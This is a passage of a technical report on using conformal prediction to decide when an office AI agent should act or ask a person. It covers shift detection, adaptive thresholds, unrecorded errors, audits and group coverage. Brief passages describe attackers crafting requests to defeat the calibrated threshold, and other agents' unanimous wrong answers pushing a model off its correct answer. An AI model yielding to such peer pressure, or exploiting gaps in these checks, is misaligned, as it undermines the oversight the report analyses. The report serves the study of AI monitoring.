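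Detection can still be slow. Suppose the revised calendar tool changes the correct action for 12 percent of tasks, which lowers coverage from 90 to 78 percent, and the model gives the new correct action almost no probability. The p-values of those tasks are close to 0 and the rest stay uniform. With the payoff above, the wealth grows by just under 1 percent per task and reaches 100 after about 520 labelled tasks. By then the agent has made about 60 more misses than it would have at 90 percent coverage. A payoff of 3.28 for p-values up to 0.05 and 0.88 for all others would reach 100 in about 52 tasks, but the bettor would have to guess the form of the shift beforehand.

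*Exchangeability Testing*, part of the documentation for the conformal prediction library MAPIE, warns that a test that raises no alarm doesn't prove exchangeability, since no single test can detect every violation. It also tells users to keep the tasks in their original order, because shuffling removes the pattern the test looks for. The labels can arrive late and cover only some tasks, as long as the labelled batch is representative.

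### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

An ordinary martingale also raises an alarm when tasks become easier. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, built a version that first tries to correct for the shift. It computes p-values with likelihood-ratio weights, estimated by a classifier that compares old inputs with new ones. The bet is then against a different hypothesis, that the correct answer to any given input has the same distribution as before and that the weights are accurate. A second martingale watches only the inputs and determines when the weighting starts. For the office agent, the two together would support these diagnoses:

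| Inputs have changed | Weighted bet still wins | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Weights can correct the shift | Sales staff send more emails |
| Yes | Yes | The shift is too large for the weights | Tasks need the new invoicing tool |
| No | Yes | The correct answers have changed | The calendar tool was revised |

An unannounced replacement of an agent's language model could shift the scores, which would also produce the last pattern. The company would have to rule this out before relabelling its tasks.

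In a test on medical spending records, the researchers made a harmless change to the mix of patients after 500 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the ordinary method's coverage rose above its 90 percent target. The weighted version kept coverage at the target with narrower intervals and raised no alarm. When the correct answers did change, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 cases on average to detect the change, depending on the dataset, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the miss rate directly. The ordinary martingale was just as fast, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

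Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theorem. The theorem's limit on false alarms also requires that the next case not depend on the order of past cases, though it may depend on which cases occurred. An agent whose newer notes overwrite its older ones would break this condition. The researchers tested their method on tables and images, and they list agents as future work.

### Eight models in the same pandemic

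Detecting a change in the inputs gives little information about how far coverage has fallen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight tasks from one dataset of company records. In each task, a model fills in a field of a sales order, such as the payment terms or the responsible sales office. For each task, Lee trained 50 models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from the first months of the Covid pandemic, and tested them on orders from after July 2020.

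All eight tasks went through the same disruption. Coverage for the sales office stayed at 99.9 percent. Coverage for payment terms fell from 90.8 to 13.7 percent, and two other tasks also lost more than 70 percentage points. The remaining four lost between 8.5 and 18.5 points.

Three standard measures of shift flagged every task, but none had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage. One of them, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, was more than 99.9 percent accurate on all eight tasks, so its scores barely differed between them. Eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a company relying on these measures would have received the same warning for the model whose coverage held and the one whose coverage collapsed.

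Two of the failing models, for shipping conditions and sales groups, relied mainly on document numbers, few of which appeared in both periods. The sales-office model relied on the sales organization, which changed much less. In the worst cases, the models became confidently wrong, and their prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed. The rate of asking would have exposed the security agent's failure, but here it would probably have fallen.

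Lee proposes checking before deployment how much a model depends on its single most important feature. Across 16 tasks from several fields, this dependence had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage for gradient-boosted decision trees, the main type of model in the study. For neural networks the correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant, so the check offers little help with language models. The sizes of the losses don't apply to agents either. But the shift measures failed because they track the inputs, while coverage depends on the scores, and this is also true for agents.

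Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that after an alarm, the old guarantee may have to be suspended and rebuilt under the new conditions. In the meantime, the system could fall back on human review. The office agent would then ask about every task until the company had enough new labels to set a new threshold.

### Moving the threshold after each mistake

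The company could instead correct the threshold continuously. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, replaces the fixed error level $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every task:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct action and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The threshold for task $t$ is set so that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the calibration scores fall below it. With a 10 percent target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which raises the threshold and makes the agent more cautious. A hit raises the level by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level stays steady only if one task in ten is a miss.

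The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof relies on the working level staying between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every option, so the next task is a hit and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next task is a miss and the level falls. Each miss beyond the target rate lowers the level by a fixed amount, so an excess of misses that kept growing would push it out of that range.

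With a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 10 percent, the right-hand side is $0.91/(0.01\,T)$. After 1,000 tasks, average miscoverage is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, so it could be anywhere from 0.9 to 19.1 percent. After 10,000 tasks, it is within 0.91 percentage points.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predicted vote totals for about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. With a fixed threshold, coverage fell whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while with the adaptive threshold it stayed near 90 percent throughout.

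Restoring coverage often requires larger prediction sets. On the three supply-chain tasks where coverage had fallen by more than 70 points, Lee found that adaptive conformal inference recovered between 47.5 and 71.8 points. But on the task with 459 options, the sets then contained between 74 and 89 percent of the options. With sets that large, an agent would avoid wrong actions only because it would hardly act at all.

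### What a long-run average leaves out

The ordinary guarantee applies to each task before the agent handles it. If exchangeability holds, the 500th task has a 90 percent chance of coverage, averaged over calibration sets. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only a miss rate near 10 percent over the whole period, not a chance of coverage for any particular task.

A rule can meet this guarantee without using any information from the request. If it includes every option in nine out of ten sets and leaves the tenth empty, its miscoverage is exactly 10 percent.

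The update rule can behave almost as badly. With a step size of 11, the guarantee is much tighter than before, within 0.11 points after 1,000 tasks. The working level starts at 0.1 in this example. If the first set contains the correct action, the level jumps to 1.2, so the second set is empty and the level drops to −8.7. The next eight sets are full and bring it back to 0.1. If the first set misses the correct action, nine full sets follow. Either way, there is one miss in every ten tasks, and the model's scores affect only one of the ten sets. The bound alone does not rule out this step size, though nobody would choose it.

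An ordinary step size can produce a milder version of this problem. Suppose again that the revised calendar tool has changed the correct action for 12 percent of tasks, and that the company keeps its old calibration scores, all of which are lower than the score of the new correct action. No threshold taken from those scores will include the new action. The updates push the working level down to about 0, where the agent includes every option on roughly one task in six and leaves out the correct action on the remaining affected tasks. The average error rate is then five sixths of 12 percent, or 10 percent, which is on target. Yet on most of the affected tasks the model still gives 0.95 to editing the event, and the agent edits it without asking. Recomputing the calibration scores from recent tasks, as Gibbs and Candès recommend, would avoid this.

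They also bounded how much the chance of a miss at a single step typically differs from the target, assuming that conditions change slowly and in a particular random way. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges that those assumptions can't be expected to hold in practice. It gives a bound over shorter periods without them, but this bound still averages over the tasks in each period.

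Averages are least useful when good performance later can't make up for a mistake, such as a car crash. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used an online threshold to decide when a simulated car should switch from a fast driving policy to a safe one. Each run lasted 40 seconds unless the car crashed. When the researchers raised the top speed beyond what the policies had trained on, the fast policy lasted 19.4 seconds on average and the switching policy lasted 37.8. That is a large improvement, but an average below 40 seconds means some runs still ended in a crash.

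The guarantee also assumes that the system is "eventually safe", meaning that if the threshold stays high for long enough, the error rate falls below the target. A car can meet this assumption by slowing down. The office agent can meet it by asking about everything, if the people it asks answer correctly. However, the average would still count a payment to the wrong supplier as one miss, offset by nine correct calendar entries.

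### Errors that nobody records

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after each task on whether the prediction set contained the correct action. When the method is used to predict a vote count or a share price, the true value becomes known without any extra effort. When the office agent asks a person for help, the person's choice shows which action was correct, but when the agent acts alone, often nobody checks whether it acted correctly.

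Suppose the agent asks about 600 of 1,000 tasks, and the right action is missing from the options on 40 of those. It handles the other 400 alone and gets 60 wrong. True miscoverage is 10 percent, which is the target. Miscoverage appears to be 4 percent if the company's log counts every unchecked action as correct, and 6.7 percent (40 of 600) if the log leaves those actions out. In both cases the update rule makes the agent ask less often, so more errors go unrecorded. Complaints would reveal only errors that somebody noticed.

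Several methods work with less feedback. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, assume the user can identify the correct answer only if the prediction set contains it. For example, a search tool's user can pick only from the documents shown. Their method requires tasks to be drawn independently from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that requirement. Both methods fit an agent whose users confirm the correct option whenever they see it, even if the agent has already taken it.

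*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a language model's answers. The method is meant to control the error rate among the questions the model answers, which is closer than coverage to what an agent's owner wants. But it depends on users rating the answers, and on those ratings being correct.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system gets no feedback on its own predictions. On each task, the system either produces a prediction set and doesn't learn the correct answer, or hands the task to someone who supplies it. The system chooses at random which tasks to hand over. Over $T$ tasks, it hands over an expected share of $T^{-1/3}$, which is 10 percent of 1,000 tasks and 1 percent of a million.

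The random choice matters because an agent that asks only when it is unsure never learns about its confident mistakes. Each answer lets the system work out how every possible threshold would have done on that task. If it hands over one task in ten at random, it counts each result ten times, so on average its estimates reflect all the tasks.

Each threshold earns a reward of between $\beta$ and 1 when its set contains the correct answer, with more for smaller thresholds, and nothing otherwise. The user chooses $\beta$. Always keeping every option earns exactly $\beta$ per task, and the method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed threshold. Since only covered tasks earn a reward, and never more than 1, expected coverage is at least $\beta$ minus the average shortfall. With $|M|$ candidate thresholds, the recommended settings give

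$$\text{expected coverage} \ge \beta - \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\ln |M|}\right)T^{-1/3}.$$

With eleven candidates, the subtracted term is 41 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 4.1 after a million. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would need almost three years to reach a million. This is a worst-case bound, and Skalse and colleagues note that actual coverage can be higher. They also count every task handed over as a miss.

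The guarantee allows an adversary to choose the stream of tasks, but the stream must be fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover users who react to the agent, or an agent whose actions change which tasks it receives next.

### The cost of random audits

A company can learn about an agent's errors without taking tasks away from it by having a person check a random sample of its actions afterwards. If an auditor checks 500 of 10,000 actions the agent took alone and finds an error rate of 5 percent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, the auditor has to check about 300 actions and find no errors. For a rate below 0.1 percent, the number rises to about 3,000.

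The company could also use the audits in the update rule. If it checks one unaided action in 20, it can count each error it finds as 20 errors and the unchecked actions as none, which gives the correct error count on average. But with a step size of 0.01, one discovered error would lower the working level by about 0.2, from 10 percent to below zero, and the agent would ask about everything for the next 100 tasks or so. To keep the adjustments as small as before, the company has to divide the step size by 20. The bound after 10,000 tasks then grows from 0.91 points to about 18, and this doesn't include the random variation from which actions were audited.

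The company could check every payment but only one calendar change in 50, as long as it chooses the calendar changes at random and counts each one it checks as 50. The audit still comes after the action, so if the agent emails a contract to the wrong auditors, the audit improves the next threshold but doesn't get the contract back. Checking the email beforehand would prevent the error, but then a person would be doing the work the agent was supposed to save.

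### Language-model agents with an online threshold

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses online calibration to train an agent that divides work between a cheap language model and an expensive one. In each round, the cheap model (one of two small Llama models) reasons and answers a question. The expensive model, GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and either agrees or gives a corrected answer. A small neural network then chooses the cheap model's answer, GPT-4o's answer or another round, with a maximum of four rounds.

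The network gives each of these three actions a probability, and the agent follows every action whose probability reaches a threshold, so it may return several answers. Training adjusts the network to lower the cost while an online rule adjusts the threshold after each question to hold coverage at the target. These are the results on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources, with a target of 90 percent:

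| Method | Total cost | Coverage | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, deciding when to stop | 827 cents | 90.8% | 2.39 |
| Cost-aware training, no threshold | 4.7 cents | 83.2% | 1.00 |
| Cost-aware training, threshold set afterwards | 7.8 cents | 90.5% | 2.19 |
| Cost-aware training, threshold set online | 7.5 cents | 89.7% | 2.38 |
| Network and threshold trained together | 6.6 cents | 90.2% | 2.35 |

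Training the network and threshold together cost 12 percent less than the cheaper of the two alternatives with a threshold. The saving ranged from 8 to 58 percent across the two datasets and two small models, although Si and colleagues summarize it as a reduction of up to 30 percent.

A question counts as covered here if the returned answers include the correct one, or if neither model would have produced the correct answer in any round. An agent with 90 percent coverage may therefore answer far fewer than 90 percent of questions correctly. It also returns more than two answers on average, so under the ask-for-help rule a person would often have to choose among them.

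The online rule works in training because the researchers know the answer to every training question. Before testing, they set the final threshold on 200 held-out questions with ordinary conformal prediction, then keep it fixed. The deployed agent's guarantee therefore depends on new questions being exchangeable with those 200. The test questions came from the same datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would perform after a distribution shift. To keep updating the threshold during deployment, the agent's owner would need correct answers to at least a random sample of users' questions.

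## Could an open-ended software agent ever be exchangeable with its calibration data?

An open-ended agent takes on whatever tasks its users think of, rather than a fixed list. The methods so far try to limit or repair the damage when those tasks stop resembling the agent's calibration tasks. A more basic doubt is whether the two sets of tasks could ever be exchangeable.

The weaker claim is that exchangeability fails in practice for deployed agents, and the stronger is that no calibration set could satisfy it, however large or recent.

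The weaker claim rests on two empirical premises, that requests, tools and models change after calibration and that some of these changes alter the scores of correct actions. Its conceptual premise is that exchangeability requires exactly the same joint distribution in every order, so any such change breaks it. Taken literally, the conclusion is true of almost every deployed system, but it is not very informative because a company needs to know how much coverage it will lose. The losses measured in earlier sections range from almost no coverage to all of it.

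The stronger claim needs more.

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list the tasks that an open-ended agent may receive | Conceptual |
| The source of those tasks doesn't stay the same | Empirical |
| Users give a more capable agent harder tasks | Empirical |
| Some people choose their inputs after seeing how the calibrated agent behaves | Empirical |
| Data collected beforehand can't represent inputs that someone chose in response to the threshold | Conceptual |

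### Dependence within runs and between them

Statisticians writing in 2026 mostly argue that exchangeability is doubtful rather than impossible for deployed systems. Xie calls it hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops and updates shift the model's behaviour. Lu (2026) writes in *One Probability, Two Roles* that systems whose predictions shape their future data typically violate exchangeability. Xie and Lu both argue from how such systems work, and neither measures how far coverage falls.

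A company that calibrates on whole runs doesn't need the steps within a run to be exchangeable, so some of the reasons given for doubting exchangeability don't apply to it. These include Lin and colleagues' point that independent draws are a poor assumption for agents that interact with an environment over many steps, and Xie's similar point about conversations with several turns. But dependence between runs still matters, for example when users learn from one run what to ask in the next.

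### New kinds of task from the same source

Tasks can be new without violating exchangeability, so the stronger claim doesn't follow from the fact that an open-ended agent keeps meeting tasks unlike any in its calibration set.

Suppose the company sorts 1,000 logged tasks into kinds and finds that 150 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task is of an unseen kind is 150/1,000, or 15 percent. The next task is of an unseen kind exactly when, once added to the log, it is the only one of its kind among the 1,001 tasks. If the tasks are exchangeable, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to have come last, so the chance is the expected number of such tasks divided by 1,001. The company can't know that number yet, but it should be close to 150.

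The 15 percent again comes from the rank argument, so it depends on exchangeability. The calibration tasks came from the same source and also include one-off tasks, whose scores help set the threshold. The office agent's model writes new candidate actions for each request, so a prediction set can contain an action that never appeared in the log. Average coverage is therefore still 90 percent.

Novelty reduces coverage when the agent can only choose answers it has seen before. Suppose the office agent can only file each incoming email under a client already in the log. If 15 percent of emails come from new clients, it gets at least those wrong. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that coverage then lies between 75 and 85 percent for a 90 percent target, even though the emails are exchangeable. They also describe an exchangeable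 sequence that never runs out of new labels. After $n$ observations, the next label is new with probability $\theta/(\theta+n)$, where $\theta$ is a fixed positive number. With $\theta = 100$ and 100 observations, the next label has a 50 percent chance of being new, so coverage can't exceed 50 percent.

Their repair adds a placeholder for "a label not seen before", much like KnowNo's option for a plan not on the list. The method removes the placeholder only if a test rejects the hypothesis that the label is new. If the test uses only the label counts, its p-value is

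$$\frac{M_1 + 1}{n+1},$$

where $M_1$ is the number of one-off labels. For 150 one-offs in 1,000 emails, this is 15.1 percent. That exceeds the entire 10 percent error allowance, so the placeholder stays in every set and the agent always asks.

The test can do better by using the emails themselves and counting only the one-off emails that look at least as familiar as the new one. If the company reserves half of its error allowance for this test, the agent can drop the placeholder when at most 49 of the 150 one-offs look that familiar. The other half has to cover ordinary errors, so the sets of known clients grow.

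The company can also use the rate of new kinds to check exchangeability. In an exchangeable stream, the chance that the next task is of an unseen kind can't rise as the log grows, because a longer log leaves fewer kinds unseen. If the estimate was 15 percent and 30 percent of the next 200 tasks are of new kinds, the source has probably changed, since the standard error is only about 2.5 points. The new invoicing tool would have this effect. Unlike a rare request, a task that needs the tool couldn't have arrived in March, before the tool existed.

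### What exchangeability commits a company to

A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti makes clear how much a company assumes when it treats an endless stream of tasks as exchangeable. Let $X_t$ be 1 if a fixed prediction rule misses the correct action on task $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. If the infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution $\mu$ such that

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta),$$

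where $k$ is the number of misses among the first $n$ tasks. The sequence behaves as if chance picked a miss rate $\theta$ once, at the beginning, and every task were then an independent miss with that probability. The company may not know $\theta$, but it has to assume that the rate in October is the same as in March.

The forecast also can't depend on the order of the results. Suppose 10 of the last 100 tasks were misses. The formula uses only the number of misses, so the forecast for the next task is the same whether those ten were spread over the year or all came after Monday's tool update. A manager who would worry more in the second case doesn't believe the tasks are exchangeable.

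De Finetti thought of probability as a person's degree of belief. In that sense, a company that has no idea in March what will change might reasonably treat its tasks as exchangeable, but this doesn't guarantee that its miss rate will still be 10 percent in October. Lu's paper explains that coherent beliefs keep a forecaster from making bets that are certain to lose, but don't make the forecasts match what happens. For that, the tasks themselves have to behave as the forecaster believes.

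Lu also proves that a long-run rate need not exist, even for someone who knows the exact chance of success at every step. The proof for learning systems uses a system that keeps switching between two actions, so its average reward never settles. Similarly, if the office agent's miss rate alternated between 5 and 15 percent, and each period contained ten times as many tasks as the last, its average miss rate would swing between about 6 and 14 percent forever. Lu doesn't claim that such behavior is typical, but exchangeability would rule it out.

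De Finetti's theorem applies only to sequences that could continue forever. In the exchangeable pair of requests from the start of the report, when the first request was hard, the second was also hard only a quarter of the time. That pair can't be extended to even three exchangeable requests, because the number of hard requests among the three would have zero variance. It would always have to be 1.5, which is impossible for a count.

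The guarantee for 99 calibration tasks and one new task requires only that those 100 tasks be exchangeable. A company can make a finite batch exchangeable by shuffling it, without assuming a permanent miss rate. If it wants one threshold to work indefinitely, it comes close to making that assumption.

### Do the stronger grounds rule out every calibration set?

The first argument against exchangeability is that an open-ended agent has no stable population of tasks. The Good–Turing case shows that a source of tasks can be stable even if nobody can list every possible task, so the argument depends on the empirical premise that the source itself changes. That premise is well supported for long periods, but much less so for a single afternoon. It rules out a calibration set that stays valid forever, but a recent one might still be valid for a short time.

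The second reason is that people give the agent harder tasks as it improves. Employees who see a new version handle calendar requests may start to give it contracts. Suppose the new version's scores on old tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Recalibrating on those tasks for 90 percent coverage gives a threshold of about 0.45. If scores on the harder tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, coverage falls to about 45 percent. Recalibrating on the old log can't correct for this, because the log contains only tasks that people thought the old version could handle.

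This premise is plausible, but neither Xie nor Lu measures it. If it is true, calibration lags behind use, though the company can collect fresh tasks once employees settle on a new level of difficulty and calibrate on those until the next upgrade. Even the impossibility result for environments that react strongly to a predictor concerns coverage at the eventual stable point, not for the next batch of tasks. Model replacement and test recognition likewise support the weaker claim, since a company can recompute scores after replacing the model and calibrate on live tasks if the agent recognizes tests.

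The third ground does give an impossibility. Suppose an attacker can study the calibrated agent and, for any threshold low enough to exclude some options, find a request whose correct action scores above it. If the attacker sends only such requests, the agent's coverage is zero. More calibration data would change the threshold, but the attacker would then choose different requests. The only safe prediction set includes every option, which means the agent always asks. The theorem that covers any data distribution doesn't help, because the company would have to know how the attacker chooses requests.

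The attacker may be able to cause a shift from the calibration data without changing the question. Hu and Su describe the pressure of other agents' unanimous wrong answers as a shift that an adversary can control. Under this pressure, the model often abandons the correct answer it would have given alone.

This impossibility applies only to the tasks that attackers control. If they send 5 percent of tasks and the rest are exchangeable with the calibration set, overall coverage is at least $0.95 \times 0.90$, or 85.5 percent. A company can use this figure only if it can limit the attackers' share, which is easier for requests from its own employees than for emails from anyone.

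### Sampling from current traffic

A company can make its calibration tasks exchangeable with the rest of its traffic by choosing them from that traffic at random. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive during the day and the office agent processes them overnight. Before it starts, people pick 99 invoices at random and record the correct action for each. The agent computes its threshold from those 99 and handles the other 901.

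Each of the 901 invoices is exchangeable with the 99, even if some need a new tool and a dishonest supplier wrote others to exploit the agent. As with the shuffled archive, the 90 percent guarantee therefore holds without any assumption about where the invoices came from.

Lu calls this a design-based regime, in which the probabilities come from randomization that someone carried out, as in a randomized experiment. It is a counterexample to the stronger claim, taken literally, because the calibration set satisfies exchangeability even though the agent's inputs are unrestricted.

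But the guarantee holds only if the model, prompt and tools are the same for the sampled invoices and the rest, and handling one invoice does not affect the score of another. An agent that writes notes to a shared memory as it works would break the second condition. People also have to do a tenth of the work, and the other invoices have to wait until they finish.

Most office requests can't wait overnight. If the agent must answer within a minute, the company can calibrate only on tasks that arrived earlier, and no random choice among October's tasks makes them exchangeable with November's. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a study of language models that debate exam questions before answering, cites calibrating on one exam year and testing on another as an example of a shift, and reduces the problem by splitting the questions at random. A random split of several years' questions produces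 a valid guarantee for that pool, but extending it to next year's exam still requires assuming that the exam will resemble the earlier ones.

Frequent sampling of calibration tasks weakens the assumption needed for coverage. Suppose the task distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.01 each week, and the shifts add up. A threshold set on last week's tasks loses at most 1 percentage point of coverage this week, while one set in March could have lost 30 by October. But this still assumes that future weekly shifts will stay that small. If a new tool arrives on Monday and half of that day's tasks need it, last week's sample won't reflect the change.

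The effort of sampling depends on how long each check takes. Mouzouni's reliability levels require a person to check only 50 to 100 answers, at a few seconds each, so a company could repeat the checks every week. That estimate is for single questions, and checking whether an agent booked the right call, found the right contract and sent it to the right auditors would take longer. Mouzouni also describes the guarantee as free of assumptions about the data distribution. The questions may have any distribution, but new questions must still be exchangeable with those the person checked.

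### A narrower job, or a weaker promise

The company could instead restrict the agent to a job with a definable population of tasks, such as rescheduling calls for the finance department in one calendar tool. A filter would send every other request to a person. The company would apply the same filter to the calibration tasks, so the calibration set and the agent's tasks in deployment would contain only requests of this kind.

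*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) takes this approach to language models that judge other models' outputs. The method gave consistent results on four benchmarks, covering summaries, open-ended dialogue, safety and instruction following. The paper recommends it only when the calibration data come from the target domain. According to the paper, the bounds may become less tight if the topics shift or someone rewords the prompt. This understates the problem, because without exchangeability, actual performance may fall below a bound that the company still relies on.

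Giving the office agent a narrower job greatly reduces how much it can automate. If it only moves calls, and those make up 40 percent of requests, people have to handle the other 60 percent as well as any questions the agent asks. The calendar vendor can still revise the tool, and the finance department can still hire people with different habits, but such changes are easier to notice when the job is narrow, and relabelling a few hundred calendar tasks is manageable. The restriction doesn't answer the stronger claim, though, because an agent with a fixed job is no longer open-ended.

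Xie prefers to keep the open-ended system and change the guarantee. Xie would still use conformal ideas without exchangeability, but in the versions that researchers have built for online prediction, shifting distributions and dependent data. Reliability then becomes a property of the whole stream of interactions. The company would track a score such as how often people correct the agent, and recalibrate, audit or switch off a feature when the score changes.

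These versions do not require a stable population, but they lose the guarantee about the next task. An online threshold, for instance, limits only the long-run miss rate.

Repeated use causes another problem, even when the tasks are exchangeable. The guarantee in *From Debate to Decision* holds for each round of debate separately, and only if the user chooses the round beforehand. If each of four rounds has a 10 percent miss rate and the system stops at whichever round looks most decisive, its miss rate could be as high as 40 percent. A Bonferroni correction would bring the rate back to at most 10 percent, but it would make the prediction sets larger.

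### What averages hide even under perfect exchangeability

Even if the office agent's tasks were exactly exchangeable, the 90 percent coverage would still be an average over tasks, so some kinds of task might have no coverage.

A company would prefer 90 percent coverage for each request, given the request's exact content. Researchers have proved that no method can provide this for a numerical prediction without further assumptions, unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. The result applies when inputs vary continuously, so the calibration data never contain the same input as the new case. Without an assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes, the answer could then be anything. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the limit as a requirement that any method with such a guarantee produce a trivial prediction set, which for an agent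 with a finite list of actions means a set that keeps them all.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker demand would help. Instead of covering each request separately, the method has to reach 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the tasks, whatever defines the group. There is a simple way to do this, which is to raise overall coverage to $1 - \alpha\delta$. For groups as small as 1 percent of tasks and a 10 percent error rate, that is

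$$1 - 0.10 \times 0.01 = 99.9 \text{ percent}.$$

Their main theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, no method can achieve an essentially smaller average set size. Leaving some sets empty at random is the only change that may reduce the average, but it doesn't help an agent that asks whenever its set is empty.

To see where the number comes from, take a simplified case in which every request has one correct action and the threshold is fixed. The agent then misses a fixed set of requests, which make up a share $m$ of all tasks. If $m$ is at least 1 percent, the missed requests form a large enough group, and its coverage is zero. If $m$ is smaller, we can add covered requests until the group reaches 1 percent, and the miss rate in that group is $m/0.01$. To keep this at or below 10 percent, $m$ can't exceed 0.1 percent.

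The demand is so strict because it includes groups that someone could define only after seeing the mistakes. Groups that the company names beforehand are much easier to handle. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and give every task the highest threshold of its groups. For instance, a payment requested by the sales department gets the higher of the payment and sales thresholds.

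The groups may overlap, but the collection of groups can't be too flexible for the amount of data. For text, a natural group would be "all requests similar to this one", where similarity is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. If an embedding has 1,536 numbers and the company has 767 or fewer tasks in total, the theorem implies that a guarantee for every such group is no better than the simple method. The 767 figure is only a guide, because text embeddings don't quite satisfy the theorem's assumption of continuous features.

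The difference between groups matters most when a few decisions carry most of the risk. Suppose the office agent makes 10,000 decisions in a year, and 100 of them are payments to new bank accounts. Its prediction sets miss the correct action on all 100 payments and cover 92 percent of the other 9,900 decisions. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{0.92 \times 9{,}900 + 0}{10{,}000} = 91.1 \text{ percent},$$

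which is above the company's target. If each faulty set holds a single wrong action, the agent makes all 100 payments incorrectly without asking.

The company is unlikely to notice this during calibration. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 99 calibration tasks is such a payment. If one or two are, their scores can lie above the threshold without affecting it much, because the method allows nine scores above it.

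Once the company defines these payments as a group, it can calibrate on them separately. At this frequency, it needs about 900 logged tasks to collect the nine payments required for a 90 percent target, and about 9,900 to collect the 99 required for a 99 percent target. Having the agent ask about every payment to a new account would be simpler, and would add questions on at most 1 percent of decisions.

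Neither solution helps with dangerous decisions that nobody thought to name, such as a routine-looking reply that accepts a change to a contract. To protect an unnamed group of that size, the company would have to aim for 99.9 percent coverage overall, which requires at least 999 calibration tasks and makes the agent ask far more often. The agent's prediction sets could still miss the correct action on one in ten of those dangerous decisions.
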